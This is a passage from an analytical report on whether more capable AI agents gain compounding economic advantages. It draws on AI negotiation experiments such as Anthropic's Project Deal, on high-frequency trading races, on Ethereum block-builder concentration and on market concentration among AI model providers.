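After a buyer's agent picks a seller, the two may still haggle over the price. How much the better negotiator gains from a deal matters because this gain is the first step in the suspected loop, in which more capable agents earn more and use that wealth to become more capable.

### Sixty-nine employees and four markets

The most realistic experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

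Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later exchanged the goods. The deals in the other three were only for comparison, but participants didn't know which market was real until after they had taken a survey.

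In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. That is a large difference, since the average participant in the real market made 5.4 deals, counting both purchases and sales. Opus agents may have taken some of those extra deals from Haiku agents in the same market, so giving everyone Opus wouldn't necessarily add two deals per person.

Opus also got better prices. For the same item, it earned on average $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are about 13 and 12 percent of the mean price, which was $20.05 (the median was $12). Over 5.4 deals, they would add up to roughly $14 a person. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

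Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but these averages cover different items, which makes the gap look about twice as large as it is. Even the item-by-item estimates may be too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own deals, and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

### The people who lost out didn't notice

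Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant balanced. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If the model made no difference to them, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

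Two more results were inconclusive. Items offered by Opus were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on whether items sold or at what price. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but they had asked for higher prices to begin with. The prompt scaffold in the freelance simulation succeeded, but it taught agents a strategy, whereas most of these instructions probably changed only their manner.

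The experiment is strong evidence that the model made a difference in this market, but the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The volunteers worked for an AI company and traded with colleagues, and some of them asked their agents to be nice. Sellers with more at stake might exploit a weak agent more aggressively.

### A small difference in price can be a large difference in profit

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. In the main comparison, the strong agent was DeepSeek-R1 and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. The models are now well out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

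Weak sellers facing a strong buyer received 9.5 percent less on average than a strong seller did. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid roughly 2 percent more than a strong buyer did. These percentages come from 39 negotiations with an average price of about $1.4 million, so expensive properties largely determine them.

Weak buyers probably lost less than weak sellers because the list price limited how much they could overpay. When both agents were strong, they settled on a price only about 6 percent below the list price, so a buyer that got no discount at all would have overpaid by 6.5 percent. A seller could be talked down much further. In Project Deal, which had no official list price, the stronger model gained about as much when buying as when selling.

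The 9.5 percent is a loss of revenue, and the percentage loss of profit is larger. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, DeepSeek-R1 sellers gave an average discount of 6 percent and GPT-3.5 sellers gave 17 percent. If the goods cost the seller 80 percent of the list price (a hypothetical figure), DeepSeek-R1 would keep 14 percent of the list price as profit and GPT-3.5 would keep 3 percent. Across all their negotiations as sellers, DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much profit as GPT-3.5.

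GPT-3.5, a weaker negotiator, closed an above-average share of its deals, while o3, the best negotiator overall, closed a below-average share. Counting completed sales could therefore make the weaker agent look like the market leader even though the stronger one earned more.

Another measure of the advantage is the share of the surplus an agent keeps, where the surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), o3 kept 44 to 50 percent of the surplus when buying, depending on how much the item was worth to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17 percent on the least valuable items and 30 percent on the most valuable.

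### When the models come from different companies

Liang and Xu (2026) found a less simple pattern in a larger study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, which ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In these negotiations, a supplier makes a product for $30 a unit and a retailer resells it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

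Within one company's range, the stronger model did better in both roles. The table shows average profits per deal for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini:

| Role and model | Profit against GPT-5-mini | Profit against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller using GPT-5-mini | $777 | $680 |
| Seller using GPT-5.2 | $931 | $926 |
| Buyer using GPT-5-mini | $655 | $562 |
| Buyer using GPT-5.2 | $824 | $607 |

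Switching to the stronger model raised a seller's profit by 20 to 36 percent and a buyer's by 8 to 26 percent, depending on the opponent.

Between companies, no single ranking held. Liang and Xu paired the three companies' leading models with one another, and each model's average share of the combined profit depended heavily on its role:

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
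| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |

Qwen3-Max got more than GPT-5.2 when buying and much less when selling. When two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiated with each other, the buyer took 91 percent, so a very unequal deal can occur without any difference in capability. But Liang and Xu never paired one company's leading model with another company's weak one. Their results show that top models have different habits, but don't show whether a weak model with the right habits could beat a strong one.

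Patience made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Each agent's instructions stated how much value it would lose with every extra round. At a patience of 0.9, a profit of $100 is worth $90 if the deal takes one round longer, and at 0.4 it is worth $40. In the tests with the two OpenAI models, buyers took about 67 percent of the profit when they were much more patient than the seller, and about 26 percent when they were much less patient.

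The factors Liang and Xu analyzed explained only 15 percent of the variation in how agents split the profit. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation, and capability for only 8 percent. These figures are weak evidence about capability gaps, because both sides in each negotiation used the same model.

Buyers and sellers with a large advantage in patience gained less from it than theory predicts. The buyers' share averaged 40 percent where theory predicted 13 percent, and 71 percent where it predicted 91 percent. If differences in skill also lead to more even splits than theory predicts, that would limit how much a strong agent can take from a weak one in a single deal.

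Capability had a clearer effect on whether agents avoided unprofitable deals. Agents were instructed not to accept a loss, but the weakest model from each company was involved in deals that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-range models and zero for the leading ones. Most of these deals involved two older models that can't reason step by step before answering.

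### Why the results differ

Whenever the two agents came from the same family of models, the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller. This held for Claude in Project Deal and for OpenAI's models in the supply-chain study, and Zhu and colleagues found the same general pattern across six sizes of Qwen. The studies disagree about models from different companies. In those pairings, a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it bargains, perhaps because companies train their models differently.

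The markets also rewarded different skills. An agent in Project Deal could search more than 500 listings and play bidders off against one another. In the supply-chain game, each agent had one possible partner and earned nothing without a deal. It also knew all the costs, so a more capable agent had fewer ways to use its ability.

Among newer models, price is a poor guide to business skill. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), the model being tested runs a coffee roaster that trades with five other AI-run firms for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average and Claude Opus 5.5 earned $5,577, although Opus cost nearly four times as much to run. Their revenues were similar, but Sonnet's gross margin was 52 percent and Opus's was 24 percent. A simple rule-based program outearned three of the eight models. Each model was run only three times, and the ranking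 might change with different partners because the other firms all ran on Sonnet 5.5.

This matters for the loop, because an owner who spends winnings on a more expensive model won't necessarily get a better negotiator.

### If both sides upgrade

In the table of OpenAI models, each side earns more with GPT-5.2 whichever model the other side uses, so both have a reason to switch from GPT-5-mini if they can. When both switch, their combined profit rises by about 7 percent, but the seller gets more than the whole increase, and the buyer's profit falls from $655 to $607. If the buyer alone switched back, its profit would fall further, to $562.

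An advantage that comes from a model anyone can rent should therefore be short-lived, unless the weaker side can't afford the better model or doesn't know that it needs one. The survey in Project Deal is more worrying than the prices because people who don't notice that they are getting worse deals have no reason to upgrade, and the other side can keep profiting from them. Showing people what comparable items sold for might help, as might giving everyone a good baseline agent, as some have proposed.

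A weak agent may still be better than none. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers and brokers. None of these experiments compared people who had a weak agent with people who bargained for themselves.

### What winners could do with their winnings

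In Project Deal and both negotiation studies, agents couldn't spend their gains on more capability. Project Deal participants kept the model they had drawn for the whole of each market, and the other two studies examined one deal at a time. The three studies show that a stronger agent can earn more, at least within one family of models, but they don't test whether its lead grows.

Having more money could weaken an agent's bargaining. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, buyers settled sooner when they had larger budgets, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the budget where they bargained least than at the one where they bargained hardest. Newer models may not have this weakness.

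No published experiment appears to have agents bargain, spend their gains on better models and then bargain again. *Diagon* comes closest, but poor agents could probably afford the better models on sale there too. In Qian's betting market, winners could use their gains only to place larger bets. A roaster in CoffeeBench can buy one upgrade, which lets it roast more coffee but doesn't improve its model.

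Training on the freelance platform of Chiu and colleagues took time instead of money, so a rich agent couldn't buy more of it. The two top earners trained in fewer than 3 percent of rounds, compared with 13 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came fifth. Weak agents also gained more from training because they had more room to improve.

Success can also lead to more copies of an agent. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) paid 20 agents to answer arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents. They ran each version of the market ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

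When agents paid a fine for wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent, and the largest family of copies ended with 47 percent of the population. When agents paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, but not for mistakes, the largest family reached 93 percent. Most of that concentration came from selection, because the largest family reached only 32 percent when the researchers removed and copied about as many agents per round at random.

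The agents that spread there saved money by writing less, which made their arithmetic less accurate. An owner whose prompt started the winning family would have held nearly the whole market with agents that answered correctly about one time in ten.

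## Markets where trading software already competes

The experiments with AI agents cover simulated weeks or months. Trading programs have competed for real money for years, so their markets are the closest thing to a long-run record. Most of these programs follow strategies their owners fixed in advance, and many compete in contests where only the fastest program or the highest bidder earns anything.

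### Races won by millionths of a second

High-frequency trading firms run programs that react to prices in a fraction of a second and often hold shares for less than a minute. Suppose a trader has offered to sell a share for £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.02. Until the trader withdraws the offer, anyone who accepts it gains 2p. Several programs detect the news at almost the same moment, but the exchange processes messages one at a time. The program whose message arrives first can take the whole offer, leaving nothing for the others.

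*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015. Ordinary trading data leave out failed attempts, so the researchers used the exchange's record of every message. A large company's shares had about one race a minute, and the winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about a fifth of trading in the hundred largest stocks.

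The top three firms had about 55 percent of the wins and 66 percent of the losses in these races. The top six had 82 percent of the wins and 87 percent of the losses. Their larger share of the losses suggests that they led because they entered so many races, not because they won an unusually high proportion of them. If the top three won equally often, each would have about 18 percent of the wins, which is far from a monopoly.

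Speed also made a large difference to income. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, followed 16 firms that traded 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. With other differences between firms held constant, they estimated these average daily revenues:

| Speed rank | Revenue per day (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|
| Fastest | 51,000 |
| Second to fifth | 26,000 |
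| All others | 11,000 |

The fastest firms won more trades but didn't earn clearly more per krona traded. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012, firms that moved up the speed ranking increased their revenue more than firms that moved down. This is evidence that speed causes higher revenue, but only seven firms changed rank.

A firm's speed rank mattered much more than its absolute speed. In 2010 the fastest firm could react in about 62 microseconds, while the average for the top five was over 1,280. By 2014 the fastest needed about 10 microseconds and the rest of the top five had nearly caught up, but revenue stayed just as concentrated. In the replicator model, a leader stops gaining share when its rivals close the gap, but in a race, a lead of one microsecond can earn as much as a lead of a thousand. Imitation can therefore change which firm comes first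 without reducing the reward for doing so.

### Whether the fastest firms stay ahead

The HHI of the Swedish firms' revenue stayed between about 2,750 and 3,540 over the five years, with no clear trend. That is roughly the level three or four equal-sized competitors would produce. Baron and colleagues averaged daily figures, which can overstate lasting concentration, and left out firms that lost money.

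Leading firms tended to stay ahead from month to month. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next. The day-to-day figure was only 0.24, probably because luck affects a single day's results more. These numbers don't rule out gradual replacement over several years.

Firms that had just started trading a stock were slower and earned less than established ones. During their first month, their daily chance of quitting that stock was 1.4 percentage points higher, which adds up to roughly a quarter over a month of trading days.

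But the leaders' income didn't keep growing. Trading volume per firm rose over the five years while revenue per krona traded fell, so average revenue per firm stayed about the same. Baron and colleagues suggest that the firms were chasing a fixed number of opportunities. A firm could spend its profits on faster equipment, but it couldn't create more outdated offers to exploit. This limits the feedback loop from wealth to capability, because even a firm that won every race to those offers could earn no more than their total value.

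### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish had proposed a remedy with Peter Cramton and John Shim in 2015. They pointed out that even if all firms had identical technology and saw the news at the same instant, an exchange that handles messages one by one would still give the profit to one of them. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at a single price. Five programs bidding for the £10.00 share then have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards £10.02 and gives most of the gain to the seller.

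Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' trading costs, measured as the cost of liquidity, by 17 percent. They calculated this from the London data rather than testing it in a trial, and the estimate doesn't show how the trading firms' market shares would change. A batch auction is more selective than a tax or a share cap because it removes the reward for a tiny advantage in speed without penalising other capabilities. A firm with better forecasts, for example, could still beat its rivals.

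A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. Five exchanges proposed one between 2015 and 2019. If the delay applies equally to every message, the fastest firm still arrives first. To prevent this, the delay has to exempt some messages, such as cancellations, so that a trader can withdraw an outdated offer before anyone accepts it. As of 2021, Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators about which measures, if any, were appropriate.

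### How Ethereum sells its blocks

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows by one block every 12 seconds. Programs can profit from the order of transactions within a block. For example, a program that detects a large pending purchase can buy the same token just before it and sell just after it at a higher price.

Programs called searchers look for such opportunities and package their transactions into bundles. Builders combine bundles with ordinary transactions to make complete blocks. The proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add the next block, normally takes the highest bid from a builder, so a builder that bids slightly less earns nothing from that block.

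The division between proposers and builders was meant to prevent concentration. If proposers built their own blocks, those that could afford specialist software would earn more and could grow at the expense of the rest. An auction lets a small proposer sell to the same builders as a large one. The auction system, MEV-Boost, began in September 2022 and produced more than 92.5 percent of blocks by December 2025 (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*).

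Block building soon became concentrated. In the following table, the figures for 2022 and September 2024 come from Zhang and colleagues. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (Öz, Sui and colleagues, 2024) provides the figures for October 2023 to March 2024. The latest figures cover about one day and come from Rated's live tracking page, *PBS Landscape*.

| Period | Largest builders' shares of blocks | HHI |
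|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | None above 20% | – |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | Beaverbuild 35%, rsync 23%, Titan 23% | about 2,300 |
| September 2024 | Titan and Beaverbuild 88% combined | – |
| Latest snapshot | Titan 51%, BuilderNet 30%, Quasar 16% | about 3,700 |

The market has remained an oligopoly, but its members have changed. Several early leaders had faded by 2024, and Beaverbuild now builds only 0.6 percent of blocks under its own name, after moving most of its business into BuilderNet. Entry still seems possible, since Quasar is not among the builders that Zhang and colleagues list as having reached 10 percent by August 2025.

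### Better software or better access

In the first half of 2023, builders competed mainly on the quality of their software. According to Zhang and colleagues, better software didn't give any builder a lasting lead, because blockchain transactions are public and rivals could study and copy whatever worked. Concentration rose sharply only when access to private transactions became the main advantage.

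Anyone who sees a profitable trade can copy it, so searchers send their bundles privately to builders they trust, sometimes to only one. Öz and colleagues found that privately sent transactions provided 67 percent of blocks' value while using about 20 percent of their space. Zhang and colleagues later identified 75 exclusive sources of transactions that supplied 71 percent of builders' trading-related revenue.

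Private bundles create a feedback loop. A searcher usually earns nothing if its builder loses the auction. A bundle sent only to a builder that wins 40 percent of blocks has a 40 percent chance of getting into the next one, compared with 5 percent at a small builder. The large builder therefore attracts more valuable bundles, which let it bid more and win more blocks. This corresponds to the case in the earlier two-agent model where size increases an agent's advantage.

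*Private Order Flows and Builder Bidding Dynamics* (2024) notes that rsync receives fewer private bundles when its market share falls. This feedback could speed up a leader's decline as well as its rise.

Some builders have avoided the need to attract searchers by running their own. Beaverbuild and rsync both did this, which gave them a steadier supply of valuable transactions than Titan had at the time.

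A newcomer without private bundles can bid more than its block earns, hoping that a larger market share will attract searchers. That helped rsync rise from a weak position in January 2023 to third place. But Öz and colleagues found three other builders that won more than three-quarters of their blocks at a loss, and none had more than about 3 percent of the market. Attracting one very profitable searcher isn't enough either. One small builder received 97 percent of such a searcher's payments, yet its market share hardly grew.

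Access seems to matter more than skill in simulations too. In *From Competition to Centralization* (2024), block building stayed competitive when all builders had the same speed and the same access to transactions. This suggests that sharing access could prevent concentration, if searchers would agree to share. Zhang and colleagues argue that concentration is inevitable under the present system because larger builders have lower costs and better information, and newcomers start without private bundles, but the history of one market isn't enough to establish inevitability.

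BuilderNet tests that idea in practice. Its founders, including Beaverbuild, wanted to reduce concentration by sharing transactions among several operators, using secure hardware to keep the contents private. It now has 30 percent of the market. But the investment firm Greenfield reports that many of the searchers and trading services that had favoured Beaverbuild came to prefer Titan after Beaverbuild moved to BuilderNet. *Boost+* (2026) adds that BuilderNet lacks a formal way to align its participants' incentives or encourage better block-building software.

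Block counts may now understate Titan's lead. Greenfield estimates that Titan builds about half of all blocks but receives 80 to 85 percent of the surplus that builders keep. That would put the HHI of the surplus above 6,400, compared with 3,700 for blocks. Greenfield has invested in Titan's parent company, as Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) disclose in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I*, so it is not a neutral source. Even in early 2024, when Titan and rsync built almost the same number of blocks, Titan's measured profit was $19.7 million and rsync's was $4.3 million. Those figures leave out anything rsync earned through its own searchers.

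### What the separation protected

Proposer-builder separation gave large and small proposers access to the same bids, as its designers intended. But it also moved competition to block building, where a few specialists win nearly every block. These builders can choose which transactions to leave out, so their concentration makes censorship easier.

The protection for proposers also depends on competition among builders. Suppose the best builder can make a block worth 10 and the next best, one worth 9. The best builder has to bid just over 9 to win, so the proposer gets most of the value. If the next best block is worth only 4, a bid just over 4 is enough. Small and large proposers still receive equal treatment, but both lose money to the builder. A large proposer might then find it worthwhile to build its own blocks again, which the separation was meant to prevent.

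Ethereum's developers plan to make the separation of proposers and builders part of the blockchain's own rules, in an upgrade described in *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026). The separation currently depends on outside software and on intermediaries that pass bids to proposers. The upgrade is scheduled to reach a test network on 15 December 2026 but has no date for the main network, according to *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (EconoTimes, 2026). The upgrade doesn't by itself give rival builders access to private bundles, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce concentration among builders.

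### Arbitrage in prediction markets

On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Programs there can profit from inconsistent prices without forecasting anything. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. If "yes" costs 55 cents and "no" costs 42 cents in the same market, a program can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. A program can also look for inconsistent prices across related markets. For example, a contract on a team winning by more than five points should never cost more than one on the same team winning at all.

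*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from pricing inconsistencies on Polymarket. That total doesn't show whether a few traders made most of the money. The study also totals profits by account rather than by owner.

The contest for these profits is closer to the races in London, because the first program to buy the cheap contracts removes the opportunity for everyone else. The profits don't come from the process in the betting model, which moves wealth to the most accurate forecaster. A program also risks buying one contract and then finding that the price of the other has changed.

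### What carries over to AI agents

The trading evidence applies most directly to AI agents when small differences in rank decide who gets paid, as in a speed race where the second-fastest trading program gets nothing. Language-model buyers create a similar contest when they accept the first offer, and collecting offers until a deadline would work much like a batch auction. The evidence applies less directly to hiring a translator. Clients value different things and a busy agent may have to turn work away, so the second-best translator can still find clients.

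AI agents may also have more room to grow than trading programs. High-frequency traders compete over a limited number of pricing mistakes. An owner of AI agents could use its profits to enter other markets, so the size of one market would not limit its total income.

The Ethereum record is a reason to consider causes other than capability when one AI agent leads a market. Builders could copy one another's software but not one another's relationships with searchers. Similarly, rivals that rent the same model as the leader may still lack the leader's data or established clients. Better models would do little to help those rivals catch up, but shared access to the data or a portable work history might.

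Trading programs are a poorer guide to how AI agents will respond to losing. A fixed program keeps using a failing strategy until its owner changes it, but a language-model agent might notice the failure and try something else within minutes. This could help rivals catch up with a leader, or help the leader stay ahead. Owners did revise their programs over the years, so the record includes some adaptation, but only as fast as human engineers could make the changes.

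Ethereum's auction also shows that a measure can limit concentration in one layer of a market while power concentrates in another. For AI agents, that other layer could be the companies that supply their models or bring them customers.

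## Concentration among the companies that supply AI agents

Owners of competing AI agents may all be paying the same company for the underlying model. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, studied these suppliers in the first half of 2026 and issued an opinion on the whole sector, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). The authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world market in May 2026.

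### What the 84 percent measures

The authority took the figure from Sensor Tower, a market research company. Its *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) measures market share by unique users across mobile apps and the web. Gizmodo's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* lists end-of-May shares of 46.4 percent for OpenAI's ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Google's Gemini and 10.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude, which add up to 84.4 percent.

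The figure is therefore a share of people, not of revenue or work done. The authority also uses "agent" broadly, to include chatbots that only answer questions. An owner who runs 1,000 agents through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) would probably not be counted.

A count of users also treats someone who opens an assistant once a month like someone who uses it all day. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, gives the average time each assistant's users spend on it, which allows a rough estimate of how the three divide their users' time:

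| Assistant | Share of users | Minutes per user per month | Share of the three's combined time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | 215 | 71% |
| Gemini | 27.7% | 100 | 20% |
| Claude | 10.3% | 120 | 9% |

ChatGPT has 55 percent of the three assistants' combined users but about 71 percent of the time spent using them. The 71 percent figure is a loose estimate because the minutes and the user counts may not cover the same devices. On mobile apps alone, the top three assistants by time spent in early 2026 were ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, which together had nearly 90 percent of the time, according to Sensor Tower. Claude, which has a strong web presence, wasn't in the top three.

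Business spending is a more relevant measure for agents that do paid work. The same three companies lead by this measure, but in a different order. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on language models through APIs, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent.

A high joint share doesn't mean that one company is winning. Three companies can divide 84.4 percent in very different ways. If the rest belongs to very small competitors, the HHI is:

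| Division among the three | HHI |
|---|---|
| 28.1 / 28.1 / 28.1 | 2,370 |
| 46.4 / 27.7 / 10.3 (May 2026) | 3,030 |
| 80 / 2.2 / 2.2 | 6,410 |

The actual division is about as concentrated as a market with three or four equal competitors. An agent's owner can still threaten to leave one provider for another, which wouldn't be possible in the last row. But three companies can avoid undercutting one another more easily than thirty can.

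### What a provider needs

The Autorité de la concurrence names three inputs: a generative model, good data, and enough computing power to run the model for every user. A company can train its own model, rent one through an API, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters.

Companies can enter the market for AI agents fairly easily by building on models that others have trained. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200, so a start-up can sell a legal or medical agent without paying to train its own model. Even Apple and Amazon use other companies' models in some of their assistants.

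Renting a model through an API creates the greatest dependence on its developer. The developer sets the price, often competes with its own customers, and may forbid them to use the model's output to build a competing model. Customers can also lose access. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off everyone who wasn't a US national from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, but until then a French owner whose agents relied on either model would have had to find a substitute. Running an open-weight model avoids this risk, but it takes more technical skill and the user has to find the computing power.

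### Four mechanisms from earlier platforms

The authority considers it much harder for a company to grow than to enter the market. Most of the obstacles it describes also appeared on earlier online platforms, where economists have measured their strength.

Economies of scale lower a company's average cost as it grows. *Economies of Density in E-Commerce* (Houde, Newberry and Seim, 2017) estimated that Amazon's expanding warehouse network had cut its shipping costs by more than half since 2006, because goods travelled shorter distances. In AI, the largest fixed cost is training. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking with data up to October 2024, put it at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. If two companies' models cost the same to train, the company with ten times as many customers has a tenth of the training cost per customer.

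The cost of running the model, by contrast, rises with use. The French authority cites research in which agents' tasks consumed up to 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary ones. It also cites a forecast that running models would take about two-thirds of AI computing power in 2026, up from a third in 2023. The comparison between agents and software, which a company can copy for almost nothing, is therefore weaker than it first appears. Anthropic has rented computing power from SpaceX, which owns the rival assistant Grok.

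Network effects make a service more useful as more people join. In *Dog Eat Dog*, Farronato, Fong and Fradkin studied the merger of the two largest American platforms for finding pet sitters. Users of the acquiring platform benefited from having more people to choose from, while users of the platform that closed did worse because they lost the platform they preferred. Overall, customers were not substantially better off with one platform than with two. Network effects are even weaker for AI agents. The French authority points out that one person gains nothing directly when another starts using ChatGPT. An indirect effect is possible, since a large number of users attracts advertisers and developers of add-on services.

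In data feedback, more users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) tested part of this loop in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, using Amazon's sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, but by less and less. Adding more products to the data mostly didn't help. If agents learn in a similar way, a provider with twice the data has much less than twice the advantage. But forecasting sales is far simpler than running an agent, and the largest providers may collect records of rare tasks that smaller ones never see. For agents that work inside a business, the client's own files may matter more than the provider's data.

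Defaults and switching costs keep people using the products they already have. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with desktop users. Making Google users choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Switching was easy, but many people whose default the researchers changed to Bing had little reason to think about it and never changed it back.

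This is probably the strongest of the four mechanisms for AI assistants. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners have, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. Many people use several assistants, which limits the effect. Moving all of one's work to a different assistant is harder, because the old one stores past conversations and a business has to retrain its staff. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that imports what another assistant has stored about a user, and Google followed with a similar one. Both tools need the old assistant to provide that information when asked, so its provider could block them.

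INET also describes a mechanism that earlier platforms didn't have. A leading company could use its AI to develop the next model faster, then use that model to develop the one after it. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If AI doubles the speed of research at both companies, the rival needs only three months to reach the leader's present level. If it doubles the speed only at the leader, the gap grows each year by a year of ordinary progress. This loop leads to a single winner only if the leader keeps the better research tools to itself.

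### Superstar firms and the dispute over them

Large companies have also gained market share in the wider economy, and economists disagree about why. The best-known study, *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, uses US census data from 1982 to 2012. Over that period, the average share of sales held by an industry's four largest firms rose from about 15 to 30 percent in retail and from about 38 to 43 percent in manufacturing.

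Their explanation is that globalisation and technology made customers more responsive to differences in price and quality, so the most productive "superstar" firms gained sales. In the replicator model, this corresponds to stronger selection. Superstar firms spend a smaller fraction of their income on wages, so as they grew, workers' share of national income fell, even though the share of income spent on wages changed little in the typical firm. Concentration also rose most where productivity and patenting grew fastest, as one would expect if better firms were winning.

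De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger's *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020) offers evidence for a less favourable interpretation. They estimate that the average American firm's price rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Most of the increase came from firms with already high markups, which raised them further and gained market share.

A firm with large fixed costs has to charge more than its marginal cost to survive, so a high markup doesn't necessarily mean that competition is weak. If an AI provider charges $10 for a job that costs $4 to run, the markup is 150 percent, but the company still loses money if training adds more than $6 per job. Critics of the markup estimates also object that the result depends on which expenses count as variable.

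Both explanations may be right at different times. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon found in *From Good to Bad Concentration?* that American industries became more concentrated in the 1990s as price competition grew tougher and the leaders became more productive. After 2000, concentration came with higher prices, less investment and leaders that were harder to displace. A provider that wins customers by being better could later keep them by shutting rivals out. Prices, the entry of new companies and changes in which companies lead are therefore more informative than market share alone.

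### Falling prices, new entrants and changes of rank

By these tests, the market for AI models still looks competitive. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

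When a capability becomes so cheap, a provider can't charge much for it for long. But the estimate is for a fixed level of performance, and an agent running last year's best model at a thirteenth of the price may still lose a job to one running this year's best. Owners also respond to lower prices by giving agents longer tasks. Some businesses found that their bills could double or triple when providers began charging by use, according to press reports that the French authority cites.

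Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge. The best open models, mostly from China, are some months behind the leading companies' models. For work that a six-month-old model does well, an agent's owner can refuse to pay more than the cost of running an open one. This limit would disappear if developers stopped publishing open models, or if the gap grew to years.

Companies also keep releasing new models. Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026 and Muse Ember by early November. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its index and Muse Ember 36, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder. This shows that a provider outside the top three can compete on price, but Meta is not a typical newcomer because it already had billions of users and the money to train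 large models.

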